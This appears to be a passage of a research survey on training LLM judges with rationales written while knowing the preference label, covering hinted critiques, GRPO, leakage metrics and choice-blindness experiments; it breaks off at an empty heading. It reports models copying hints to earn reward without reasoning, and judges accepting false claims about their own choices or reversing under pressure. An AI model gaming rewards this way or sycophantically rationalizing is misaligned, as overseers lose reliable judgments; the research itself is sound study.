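After three rounds on UltraInteract, taking a majority vote over 32 judgments raised STaR-DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs from 85.6% to 90.2%, but the Rationalizer's only from 90.4% to 90.8%. On RewardBench, the Rationalizer scored 58.2% with or without voting. Its 32 judgments of a pair seem to have nearly always agreed, even when they were wrong. A judge that picks a side before it starts to reason would likely show this pattern, though large training updates can also make a model's output less varied.

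### DeepSeek's hinted critiques

Liu and colleagues trained versions of their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, with and without text written by a model that had been told which response was preferred. Comparing the versions helps show how much that text adds. The judge writes principles for the task, then critiques the responses, and finally scores each one from 1 to 10. A critique counts as correct if the best response scores strictly higher than every other.

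Liu and colleagues used an existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write the critiques for their training data. The model made three attempts per question without a hint, and one attempt where they used hinted sampling, in which the prompt identified the best response. For one dataset, the hint also stated how strongly the annotators preferred that response. The researchers rejected a hinted critique only if its scores did not rank the best response first.

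A model can pass this test by copying the hint into the scores, so the test does little to remove the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues noticed, especially on reasoning tasks.

Their ablation, in which they removed one ingredient at a time, gives the following averages over four benchmarks.

| Critiques in the training data | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
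| None | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Hinted only | 67.4 | not reported |
| Unhinted only | 68.0 | not reported |
| Both | 68.8 | 69.9 |

Hinted critiques helped, both alone and on top of the unhinted ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the unhinted critiques seem to matter more, perhaps because of shortcuts in the hinted ones. The evidence for this is thin. The four benchmark scores they list for the version with only unhinted critiques average 67.7, not 68.0, which would halve its lead over the hinted version. On the benchmark of questions with checkable answers, such as math and coding, the hinted version was slightly ahead, at 58.6 against 58.2. If shortcuts had ruined the hinted critiques for reasoning tasks, the hinted version should have scored lower there.

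The clearer result came from reinforcement learning alone, which raised the average by 2.6 points with no prepared critiques of either kind. Both kinds of critique together, without reinforcement learning, raised it by about as much. Liu and colleagues also left out the hinted critiques when they trained a second model to recognise correct critiques, because they wanted its training text to resemble what the judge would write in use.

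### Putting the label in the reward

In online reinforcement learning, the judge writes several judgments of a pair without seeing the label, and the training program then scores each one by its verdict. DeepSeek-GRM and the other judges discussed here use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a group of $G$ judgments with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

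and makes judgment $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The text is always on-policy because the current judge has just written it. Like STaR-DPO, the method also learns from wrong verdicts.

Several judges from 2025 rely on this alone. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses the same reward as Chen and colleagues but gives the judge no existing reasoning to imitate. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 22,000 pairs they had constructed so that they knew which response was better. For a chat prompt, for example, the worse response was a model's answer to a distorted version of the instruction. They also rewarded consistency, giving credit only if the judge chose correctly with the responses in both orders.

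Whitehouse and colleagues compared their J1 judges with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with two rounds of DPO. At 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 85.7% to EvalPlanner's 83.0% on RewardBench, and 73.4% to 68.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style. At 70 billion parameters, the two scored nearly the same on both benchmarks. The comparison favours online training over DPO at the smaller size but does not isolate the effect of knowing the label.

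A rougher comparison bears more directly on that question. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge was trained on justifications written by a model that had been told which response was preferred. It scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 70.2% on RM-Bench, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter J1, which was trained without justifications. The gap means little because the two judges started from different models and used different pairs, but J1's scores suggest that a small judge can reach this level without such justifications.

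*GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) still trains its judge on such text. It first trains a separate "preference-proving model" whose only task is to write convincing justifications of preferences, then uses it to supply rationales for about a million examples that had none. The reasoning is that a specialist should write better rationales than a judge that also has to predict the winner.

Sun and colleagues tested several kinds of judges on the same benchmarks. On RM-Bench, GRAM-R$^2$ scored 69.8% and Con-J, which Ye and colleagues trained with hints, scored 65.6%, both below the 73.4% that Sun and colleagues took from the J1 paper for J1. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions and requires the right choice in both orders, GRAM-R$^2$ scored 43.7%, ahead of J1 at 42.0% and Con-J at 39.1%. These judges differ in too many ways for the scores to show whether label-told training helps.

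Keeping the label out of the prompt does not guarantee good reasons. As *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* points out, a right verdict may still rest on poor ones. Sun and colleagues respond by ranking label-blind judgments that reach the same correct verdict, and about 3,000 of their 8,000 DPO training pairs contrast a better-supported judgment with a worse-supported one. Compared with training on verdicts alone, their full method raised the accuracy of a judge built on Qwen3-8B from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench. The label-blind approach can therefore make up for some of the weakness of filtering by verdict.

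### Pairs the judge never gets right

Supporters of hints can reasonably reply that a judge cannot learn from successes it never has. If every judgment in a GRPO group is wrong, all the rewards are equal, every $A_i$ is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Filtering has the same problem. Sun and colleagues sample eight judgments per pair, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and discard the pair if all eight are wrong. Some of the discarded pairs may be mislabeled, but others are probably labeled correctly.

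Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, make this argument precise for math problems. Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ without a hint and $s$ with one. The chance of at least one success in $K$ unhinted and $K_g$ hinted attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g},$$

compared with $1-(1-p)^{K+K_g}$ if all the attempts are unhinted. The hinted mixture is better exactly when $s > p$. With four attempts of each kind, $p = 0.01$ and $s = 0.5$, the chance of a success is 94%, against 8% for eight unhinted attempts.

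But Phan and colleagues also found that when they put the complete solution in every training prompt, the model quickly earned high rewards by copying the answer in a few tokens, with almost no reasoning. It then did poorly on validation problems that came without hints.

Their own method shows the model only as much of a reference solution as it needs. It starts with no hint, shows the first part of the solution if every attempt fails, adds more after further failures, and removes some after a success. A hinted solution is kept only if it earns a higher reward than all the unhinted attempts, and the hint is deleted before the model trains on it. A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way averaged 26.8% accuracy on four math tests, compared with 19.7% with ordinary GRPO.

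In a simulation by Phan and colleagues, the method needed both hints and a check of the hinted solutions. The hard problems require four difficult choices, each with 16 options, so a model that starts by guessing has less than a 1 in 65,000 chance of getting them all right. Without hints, accuracy on new hard problems stayed at 0%, while the full method reached 99.5%. When the hinted solutions were not checked before training, accuracy was only 12.8%, because the model also learned systematic errors in the reference solutions.

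The version most like a rationale written with the label known always showed the complete solution, kept only successful attempts and deleted the hint before training. It scored 71.2% on the hard training problems but 1% on new ones, no better than guessing among the 100 possible answers. The model had memorised answers instead of learning how to find them. The simulation makes memorising easy because the model can skip the reasoning and name an answer directly, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real judges. Still, the Rationalizer showed a similar pattern, with good results on familiar data and poor results elsewhere.

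Two features of preference pairs make it hard for a judge to use Phan and colleagues' solution. The first, which Zelikman and colleagues warned about, is that checking the answer removes few bad rationales when there are only two options. Even in math the check is imperfect. In one of their examples, a hinted solution brings in perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors), which are irrelevant to the problem, and still passes because its final answer, 36, is right. With a preference pair, $s$ can be close to 1 even if the hinted rationales contain no useful reasoning.

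A preference label also cannot be revealed in parts. The first step of a math solution can help without giving away the result, but a label is only A or B, so any hint made from it reveals the whole label. A partial hint for a judge would have to come from somewhere else, such as the opening of a human critique that describes what to check without naming the winner.

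## How much of a rationale only restates the label

A preference label contains at most one bit of information, while a rationale can run to hundreds of words. The case for telling the explaining model the label depends on the rationale containing information that the label doesn't, such as why one response is better. A sceptic would suspect that many of the words only restate which response was preferred. Settling this requires deciding what a reader should learn from a rationale and what the reader already knows.

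### Information about the preference

Just and colleagues analyze this question in an appendix. They write $S$ for the prompt and its two responses, $Z$ for the preference ($Z=1$ if the first response won) and $R$ for the rationale. They use the conditional mutual information $I(Z;R\mid S)$ to measure how much $R$ reveals about $Z$ to a reader who already knows $S$. It is the average amount, in bits, by which reading the rationale reduces that reader's uncertainty about the preference.

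In their theorem, $R$ is not the text of the rationale. It is a single yes-or-no value for the side the rationale takes, and it matches the preference with probability $\beta$, whichever response won. Let $q$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. The theorem's long formula then simplifies to

$$I(Z;R\mid S) = H\big(\beta q + (1-\beta)(1-q)\big) - H(\beta), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

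$H(p)$ is the uncertainty about an event with probability $p$. It is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The first term is the uncertainty about which side the rationale will take, and the second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the preference.

Suppose $q = 0.7$. Rationales that always agree with the label have $\beta = 1$ and score $H(0.7) - H(1) = 0.88$ bits. This is the entire uncertainty about the preference, so no higher score is possible. Rationales that agree with the label 90% of the time support the first response in 66% of cases and score $H(0.66) - H(0.9) = 0.925 - 0.469$, or about 0.46 bits. If a coin flip determines which response each rationale supports, the score is 0.

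If an explaining model always supports the response labelled as preferred, its rationales score the maximum of 0.88 bits whatever else they say. "The first response is better because it is the better response" scores the same as a careful comparison, because the side a rationale supports already reveals the label, leaving nothing more to learn about it. Rationales that always support the losing response also score 0.88 bits, since a reader could reverse them. The maximum is highest, at 1 bit, for pairs on which annotators split evenly, and it falls to 0.08 bits for pairs on which 99% agree.

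A label-blind rationale scores 0 on this measure, however good its reasons are. The judge wrote it from $S$ alone, so a reader who knows $S$ and the 70% figure learns nothing more about the annotator's choice from the side it takes. If researchers sample such rationales until one sides with the label, and keep that one, the score rises to 0.88 with no change to the text, because the measure counts leakage as information.

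The theorem that Just and colleagues use to argue that rationales reduce the need for training data has a related weakness. One of its conditions is that the rationale and the preference each leave little uncertainty about the other, and a rationale that only names the preferred response meets this condition perfectly. The theorem also describes a model that sees the rationale while it predicts the preference, so the model could do well by reading the answer from the rationale.

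*RationalRewards* (2026), a method for training judges of generated images, applies a similar standard to real preference data. A teacher model receives the human preference as a hint and writes a rationale. The rationale counts as valid if it contains enough information to predict that preference, so one that only restated the hint would qualify.

### The annotator's own reasons

Readers of a preference dataset already have the label. What they lack is the annotator's reasons, which can be written as $W$. Just and colleagues describe the origin of a rationale as a chain, $S \to Z \to R$, in which the pair leads to the preference and the preference leads to the rationale. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a rationale usually discusses the responses themselves, and elsewhere in the appendix they let it depend on both $S$ and $Z$. In both versions, the annotator's reasons can affect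 the rationale only through the preference. If the explaining model sees only $S$ and $Z$, then for any text $t$

$$p(t \mid s, z, w) = p(t \mid s, z), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p(w \mid s, z, t) = p(w \mid s, z).$$

The first equation holds because the annotator's reasons aren't in the model's prompt, so they make no difference to what it writes. The second follows by Bayes' rule and means that reading the text should not change a fully informed reader's beliefs about those reasons.

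In the pair about ocean animals, the explaining model gets the same prompt whether the annotator chose A because it names exactly two animals or because it came first, so it will produce the same range of rationales. If it writes that A names exactly two animals, that is at most an inference about the annotator's reason, and nothing in the text shows whether the inference is correct.

This conclusion is derived from how the data is produced, not from an experiment. It assumes that the model has no other information about the annotator's reasons, so it fails if the prompt includes the annotator's comments or the model saw them in training. It may also fail if the annotator was the same model, since the same weights then shaped both the choice and the explanation. The conclusion also assumes the fully informed reader, who already knows how often people choose for each reason. Actual readers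 don't know this, so they may learn something from a model that guesses well. For example, if one response contains an arithmetic error, the error probably affected the choice, and a reader may have missed it.

The argument also applies to label-blind rationales, which the judge writes without access to the annotator's choice or reasons. At best, these rationales give the judge's own reasons.

How well a model can infer an annotator's reasons from a label depends partly on how closely the two are tied. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) gives examples from a task in which annotators decide whether a statement follows from a text or from an image. One annotator gave a statement about a girl the same label both times, but for different reasons. With the text, the annotator noted that she was playing rather than learning a new program, and with the image, that her parents were absent. In another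 example, the same doubt about whether a scene was in Colorado led to "neutral" in one case and "contradiction" in the other. Preferences between whole responses probably leave even more room for reasons and labels to vary independently.

Some reasons may be hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 kinds of human choice, such as which papers a conference accepts and which jokes readers upvote. They compared models that predict these choices from written criteria with models trained directly on the texts. One of their methods for finding criteria shows a language model many labeled examples at once and asks what would predict the labels, so the model is explaining choices it has already been told. They estimate that written criteria can capture at least 85% of the shared preference in code, math,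 journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. They do not claim to know what the rest consists of, but an explaining model that has to give its reasons in words will probably leave it out.

### What a filter keeps

Filtering also lets the label shape the rationales, but its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a label-blind judge considers one pair many times. It bases its rationale on accuracy in 60% of attempts, on concision in 30% and on tone in 10%. Accuracy leads it to choose A with probability 0.9, concision with probability 0.2 and tone with probability 0.5. The judge then chooses A in $54 + 6 + 5 = 65\%$ of attempts, and accuracy is the reason in 54 of every 65 of those attempts. The table shows which rationales the filter keeps for each label.

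| Main reason | All attempts | Kept if the label is A | Kept if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 83% | 17% |
| Concision | 30% | 9% | 69% |
| Tone | 10% | 8% | 14% |

The filter can greatly change the mix of reasons, but the resulting mix need not match the annotator's. It depends on how often the judge gives each reason and which response that reason leads it to choose. If the annotator chose A for its tone, most of the surviving rationales will still be about accuracy.

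A model that is told A won doesn't have to cite reasons in these proportions. It could cite accuracy every time because accuracy makes the strongest case, or it could cite a feature that the judge never considers. To reproduce the 83%, 9% and 8%, it would have to work out what it would have written if it had chosen A without being told, and explaining why A is better doesn't require this. Researchers could test for the difference by counting how often each reason appears in label-told and label-filtered rationales for the same pairs.

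### Separating leakage from content

Mutual information assumes a reader who notices everything in the pair of responses. A rationale that points out an arithmetic error adds nothing for such a reader, because the error is already in the response. Practical measures therefore use a trained model as the reader and test how much the rationale improves its predictions. It is difficult to keep these measures from giving a rationale credit for leaking the label.

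Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, train a reader to predict another model's answers to questions. The reader predicts each answer three times, from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the explanation counts as leaking. The score, known as LAS, is

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\big),$$

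where each $\Delta$ is the reader's accuracy with the question and explanation minus its accuracy with the question alone. Because the two groups count equally, a large number of leaking explanations can't dominate the score.

By this test, about 85% of human explanations leaked the label on a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% did on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious.

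They also compared explanations written from the question alone with explanations written for a given answer. In their better-performing setup, knowing the answer raised LAS from 3.8 to 10.3 points on the commonsense questions, where human explanations scored 14.7. On SNLI, it raised LAS from 0.6 to 6.7, compared with 4.3 for human explanations. This suggests that knowing the answer can improve an explanation's content, not just make it leak the answer more. However, the model in this setup wrote an explanation for every possible answer and then used them to choose one, so its explanations could affect the decision, unlike explanations of a choice an annotator has already made.

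People may be poor judges of the difference. Crowd workers tended to give higher ratings to explanations with more leakage, but their ratings had little relation to LAS. The automatic test also misses some leakage. When three of the researchers took the reader's place for 600 examples, they could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the model had classed as non-leaking.

LAS would be hard to use on preference pairs. A guess between two responses is right half the time, so about half of all uninformative rationales would count as leaking. Nearly all rationales written by a model that was told the label reveal the preferred response, so the non-leaking group could be empty, which would leave the score undefined.

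### Comparison with an empty rationale

Another approach is to measure what a rationale adds to a bare restatement. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, turn each question and its answer into a plain statement $b$, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One reader sees only $b$, and another also sees the rationale $r$. The score is how much more probable the second reader finds the answer $y$:

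$$\text{REV} = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b).$$

On the measure used by Chen, Brahman and colleagues, a rationale that only repeats the question and answer should score about zero. Rationales written for the correct answer scored higher on all four datasets than rationales written before the model had chosen an answer. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the first kind scored 0.78, the second 0.56 and human rationales 0.79, and crowd workers ranked the three kinds in the same order.

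This is fairly direct evidence that an explaining model can add something to the answer it is told. But the comparison favours rationales written by a model that was told the label. The other rationales accompanied answers the model chose itself, some of them wrong, and the method of choosing weakened the link between rationale and answer. Informative arguments for wrong answers can also score well on REV, which doesn't measure whether a rationale is true.

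Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, showed that leakage can still distort REV, and they proposed a measure designed to make the reader ignore the leakage. They first train a small, simple model to predict the label from the rationale alone. Such a model can't follow much reasoning, so the words it relies on are probably the ones that give the label away. Another model then rewrites those words to suit each possible label, producing several versions of each rationale. They train the reader on all the versions, penalizing it for relying on features that predict the label in some versions but not in others. The RORA score is the reader's log-probability for the true label minus that of a reader that sees only the question.

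The measures were tested on StrategyQA, whose answers are "true" or "false", so its labels have two values, as preference labels do. The table gives scores for human rationales, for the same rationales with the answer added, for restatements of the question and answer, and for the answer alone. The scales differ between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Measure | Human rationale | Human rationale plus answer | Restatement | Answer alone |
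|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its safeguards | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Without safeguards, the reader scores the answer alone more than five times as high as a human rationale. With them, the human rationale scores about three times as high as the answer, and adding the answer to the rationale barely changes the score.

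Jiang and colleagues also had four models write rationales for StrategyQA's questions and answers. On RORA, GPT-4's rationales scored 0.283, GPT-3.5's 0.253, Llama 2 7B's 0.100 and Flan-T5 Large's 0.061. Human raters ranked the four models' rationales in the same order. How much a rationale adds to the answer therefore depends heavily on the model that writes it, and Flan-T5 Large's rationales added little more than a restatement does.

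RORA doesn't test whether a rationale is factual, so a false claim that response B contains an error might score well. Preference rationales would also make its first step harder. "A is clearer than B" and "B is clearer than A" contain the same words, so the small model would need to use word order to detect the leak.

### Leakage without telltale phrases

The simplest remedy for leakage is to remove the text that refers to the label. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports searching 10,000 rationales for phrases such as "aligns with the given label". In about 50 of them, the reasoning ran backwards from the label, and annotators rewrote these rationales or cut the sentences responsible. The low count shows only that few rationales refer to the label openly.

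Deleting the words that name the label from a rationale may do little to hide the label. *READER* (2026) presents a model that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text and gives a rationale. After its developers removed the words "AI" and "human" from the rationales, a simple classifier could still predict the verdict from the remaining text. This isn't a defect if the remaining text gives good reasons for the verdict, but the test can't distinguish good reasons from slanted wording.

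Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, look at the writing process as well as the finished text. They give a model a user's question and a complete answer, and ask for the reasoning that leads from one to the other. They then measure the answer's influence in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer is to predict for a model that has read the reasoning. Trajectory anchoring compares the model's uncertainty about each next word without and with the answer in its prompt:

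$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(\text{next word} \mid \text{question, text so far}) - H(\text{next word} \mid \text{question, answer, text so far})\Big].$$

A large value means that the answer guided the writing throughout, even if none of its words appear.

Peng and colleagues found that telling the model not to reveal the answer helped little. With a strongly worded instruction, lexical anchoring fell from 41.9 to 40.5 and probabilistic anchoring from 52.3 to 49.4, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.7. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Having the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then follow it lowered all three scores, with lexical anchoring falling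 to 30.3, probabilistic to 40.8 and trajectory to 33.3.

These results suggest that when a pipeline tries to hide the hint, as *MR. Judge* does, the text may look less dependent on the label while depending on it more. Trajectory anchoring would be easy to compute for preference rationales, because it only requires running the explaining model on the same text with and without the label. Lexical anchoring would be useless, since the label is a single letter.

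### Tests for preference rationales

No published study appears to have applied LAS, REV or RORA to rationales for preference pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judge models in several languages, comes closest by testing whether a judge's verdict can still be recovered from its rationale after masking. One mask removes explicit verdicts, such as "Evaluation: B". A stronger one also removes every sentence that contains a word like "better", "preferred" or "tie". Sentences that compare two responses often give both the reason and the verdict, so the stronger mask deletes real reasons, such as "better sentence structure", but keeps "Response B is more natural", which still reveals the winner.

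Anyone who adapts the other measures should include an empty rationale, such as "A is better", as a control. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict a classifier's outputs with the help of explanations. To stop the models from solving the task themselves, they replaced the class names with labels like "Class_1". The most successful explanation only revealed which class each label stood for and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. "A" and "B" are also anonymous labels, so a measure that ranks the empty rationale above real ones is measuring leakage.

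Changing the question is another way to make leakage less useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to altered versions of a question. With explanations from GPT-3.5, the reader's accuracy rose by 1 to 20 points across all seven kinds of alteration. Most of the gain came from the reader guessing more often. When it did guess, its accuracy changed by less than 5 points and fell slightly for one kind of alteration.

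One could change the request for the ocean pair to "Name three animal species". The rationale that A names exactly two animals, as asked, implies that B should now win. "A is clearer and more direct" gives no reason to expect a change, and "A is better" still favors A, which is now the wrong response.

The support score of Sun and colleagues, part of their method for rating a judge's reasons, also gives no credit for restating the verdict. The method rates each criterion from −1 (B wins completely) to 1 (A wins completely), based on what the rationale's verified claims establish. If they establish nothing about a criterion, the method assumes the worst case for the verdict. It then takes the weighted average and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. A rationale that says only "A is better" establishes nothing about any criterion, so its average is −1 and its score is 0.

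Suppose that following the instruction has a weight of 0.7 and detail a weight of 0.3. A rationale that shows only that A follows the instruction completely and B does not gets an average of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ and a score of 0.7. If it also concedes that B is far more detailed, the score stays the same, because the method already assumed that B was. Sun and colleagues used the score on judgments written without the label, but it could also be used to compare rationales written with and without the label for the same pairs.

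## What gets written when the label is wrong

Measures of leakage show how much a rationale adds to the label, but not whether the label was right. Preference datasets contain wrong labels, and a model that is told the wrong response won can justify the label instead of objecting to it. Researchers would then have the error and a fluent argument for it, without an objection that could help them clean the data.

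### People who explain choices they did not make

Nisbett and Wilson studied a human version of this problem in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the common conclusion that the study shows introspection to be untrustworthy. Even so, the explanations people gave left out what seems to have shaped their choices.

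Unlike those shoppers, participants in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) were sometimes asked to explain a choice they had not made. The 120 participants chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% even when swaps they reported afterwards are counted.

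Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Raters found no difference in detail, emotion or confidence between explanations of real and swapped choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with preference annotation. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. After four of these comparisons, Wu used the next page to show them only the response they had rejected, tell them they had selected it, and ask them to justify the choice. Participants failed to point out the swap in 91% of the 200 trials (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

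Wu then sorted the justifications by which response they described.

| Category | What the justification refers to | Share of the 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The swap itself | 9.0% |
| Accepted | The rejected response shown on the page | 21.0% |
| Recall | The response the participant had chosen | 34.5% |
| Generic | Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

In one Accepted case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, but the next page showed a different answer that called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised the second answer's "specific and accurate information".

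Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly gave reasons for the wrong response, far fewer than one might expect from the 91%. Recall was more common, and some of the people who gave it may have sensed that something was wrong without saying so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people covertly detect some swaps. In Wu's study, 40% of participants showed some awareness, and nine described the manipulation in a later questionnaire despite not objecting to any swap. The sorting is somewhat uncertain because language models did most of it, although Wu checked their initial classifications by hand.

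As in the Recall cases, a person whose label has been swapped may still remember the original reasons, and these can appear in the explanation. An explaining model that receives only the label has no original choice to remember, so it can object only if it compares the responses itself and disagrees with the label.

### Judges told that they chose the other response

Wu also tested whether language models notice when someone misreports their choice. Fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged 200 response pairs from HH-RLHF and gave their reasons. The experimenter then replied as if the model had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. In a control condition, the reply used the same wording but named the response the model had chosen.

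Nine models accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one example from a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 first called response A "unhelpful and repetitive". It then described A as focused, clear and relevant after being told that it had preferred A.

The rates were low partly because each model's first answer was still in the conversation, where the model could check it. Wu therefore ran another version in which the first answer was a single letter, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also accepted the false report significantly more often. Six models still caught nearly every false report, and one did better without its reasons than with them. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have relied on its written reasons to notice the mismatch, but most models did not.

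Explicit pressure had a much larger effect. In this condition, the experimenter correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but called the other one much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across 13 models. Wu left out the other two models because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false report.

Another person's disagreement is some evidence that the first choice was wrong, so changing it can be reasonable. But a judge that changes its choice in nine out of ten such cases is hardly weighing that evidence.

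According to Wu, models also accepted false reports more often when their initial preference was weak. "Weak" here means that the model had chosen the response the human annotator rejected, so the false report named the response the annotator preferred. Some models may have accepted it because they reevaluated the responses and judged that one better. The result therefore doesn't establish that uncertainty made them easier to mislead.

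### "You chose A" and "A was preferred"

A model told "you chose A" can check the statement against its own earlier answer, but it usually has nothing to check "A was preferred" against. That statement is about someone else's choice and may be true even if A is the worse response. The low acceptance rates for nine of Wu's models therefore don't show that these models would object to a wrong preference label.

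The wording of the request matters too. Mahan and colleagues asked the model why A *is* better, not why it was preferred, so a model that disagrees has to reject the question's premise to answer honestly.

Wu's pressure condition is closer to this prompt because the model is also told that a particular response is better. But in that condition the model is urged to change a choice it has already made, while an explaining model has made no earlier choice. The explaining model could be more compliant because it has no earlier choice to defend, or less compliant because it isn't being urged to change its answer. Neither of Wu's conditions shows which is more likely.

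Other evidence suggests that models often go along with labels. Ye and colleagues used deliberately incorrect hints to get models to argue for losing responses. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that judges shown false source labels still tended to favour the labelled side.

*GRAM-R²* trains its preference-proving model to reproduce a justification of whatever label comes with each example. If the training data contains only justifications, it has no examples of objecting to a wrong label. The method selects the best of several justifications to improve quality, but this may make a wrong label look more convincing.

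### Explaining every label in language inference

Labels in natural language inference are a closer parallel to preference labels. They record whether a text shows a statement to be true, shows it to be false, or does neither. Researchers can give a model any of the three labels and ask it to explain why that label fits.

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked four open-weight models, two Llama and two Qwen, to explain each of three labels for 500 examples. The prompt let the models skip any label they could not reasonably justify, but three of them explained all three labels for essentially every example, and the fourth explained 2.87 on average. In an earlier study of the same examples, four human experts together explained an average of 1.76 labels.

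The gap between models and people is partly due to the task. The experts explained only the labels they had chosen. More than one label can also be valid for the same example. Still, it's unlikely that all three labels were reasonable almost every time, yet the models rarely used their option to decline. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes wrote that it had no explanation because the text did not support the statement. It gave about 4,000 explanations in total, and Zuo and colleagues removed 17 such replies.

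*NILE* (2020), an older approach, has this one-sidedness built in. It trains a separate explanation generator for each of the three labels, using only human explanations of examples with that label. The system then uses the competing explanations to choose an answer, as in one of Hase and colleagues' setups. It therefore has an argument for every label, whereas a preference dataset with rationales from a model that was told the label normally contains the argument for only one side.

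Explanations of ill-fitting labels are sometimes visibly poor. In one example from *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), a model explained the label "false" by misdescribing the text. In another, its reason for "true" did not support the conclusion. Both explanations used stock phrases and contained little reasoning about the text. A careful reader with the original text could catch these mistakes, but stronger models may make fewer of them.

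Explaining a label after the fact can work well when the label is reasonable. Zuo and colleagues report that in earlier work, *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), explanations written to fit human labels were about as useful as human explanations for estimating how a larger group of people would label the same examples. But readers can't tell from a fluent explanation whether the label is reasonable.

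### Can readers spot a wrong label?

People can sometimes find errors by rereading explanations. In the earlier study that supplied Zuo and colleagues' examples, the experts reviewed the labels and explanations after seeing everyone's reasons. If they no longer accepted any of their own explanations for a label, the researchers counted that label as an error. This worked because the experts could change their minds and had seen the case for other labels.

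Zuo and colleagues similarly had each model score, from 0 to 1, how well its own explanations supported their labels. The average score was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on the model, when it saw one explanation at a time, and fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when it saw all its explanations for the same example together. The models had justified nearly every label, but they gave those justifications lower scores when they could compare them.

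Discarding low-scoring explanations generally brought the distribution of labels closer to the choices of 100 crowd workers, especially for the larger models, although a very strict cutoff made the match worse again. A model trained after removing the errors found this way performed better than one trained after removing the errors that human annotators had found.

Readers who see only one side have a harder task. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) gave people arguments for and against possible answers to questions, including wrong answers, and found that model-written arguments changed how plausible people found the answers. The arguments also swayed language models. The researchers had picked a model whose arguments people found convincing, so the result doesn't show how persuasive model-written arguments usually are.

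These results suggest asking for the strongest argument for each response in a preference pair and comparing the two. In the ocean pair, the argument that B is more detailed looks much weaker next to the point that the request was for exactly two animals. Comparing the arguments gives the reader a chance to disagree with the label, which a single rationale from a model that was told the label does not.

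### How many labels are doubtful

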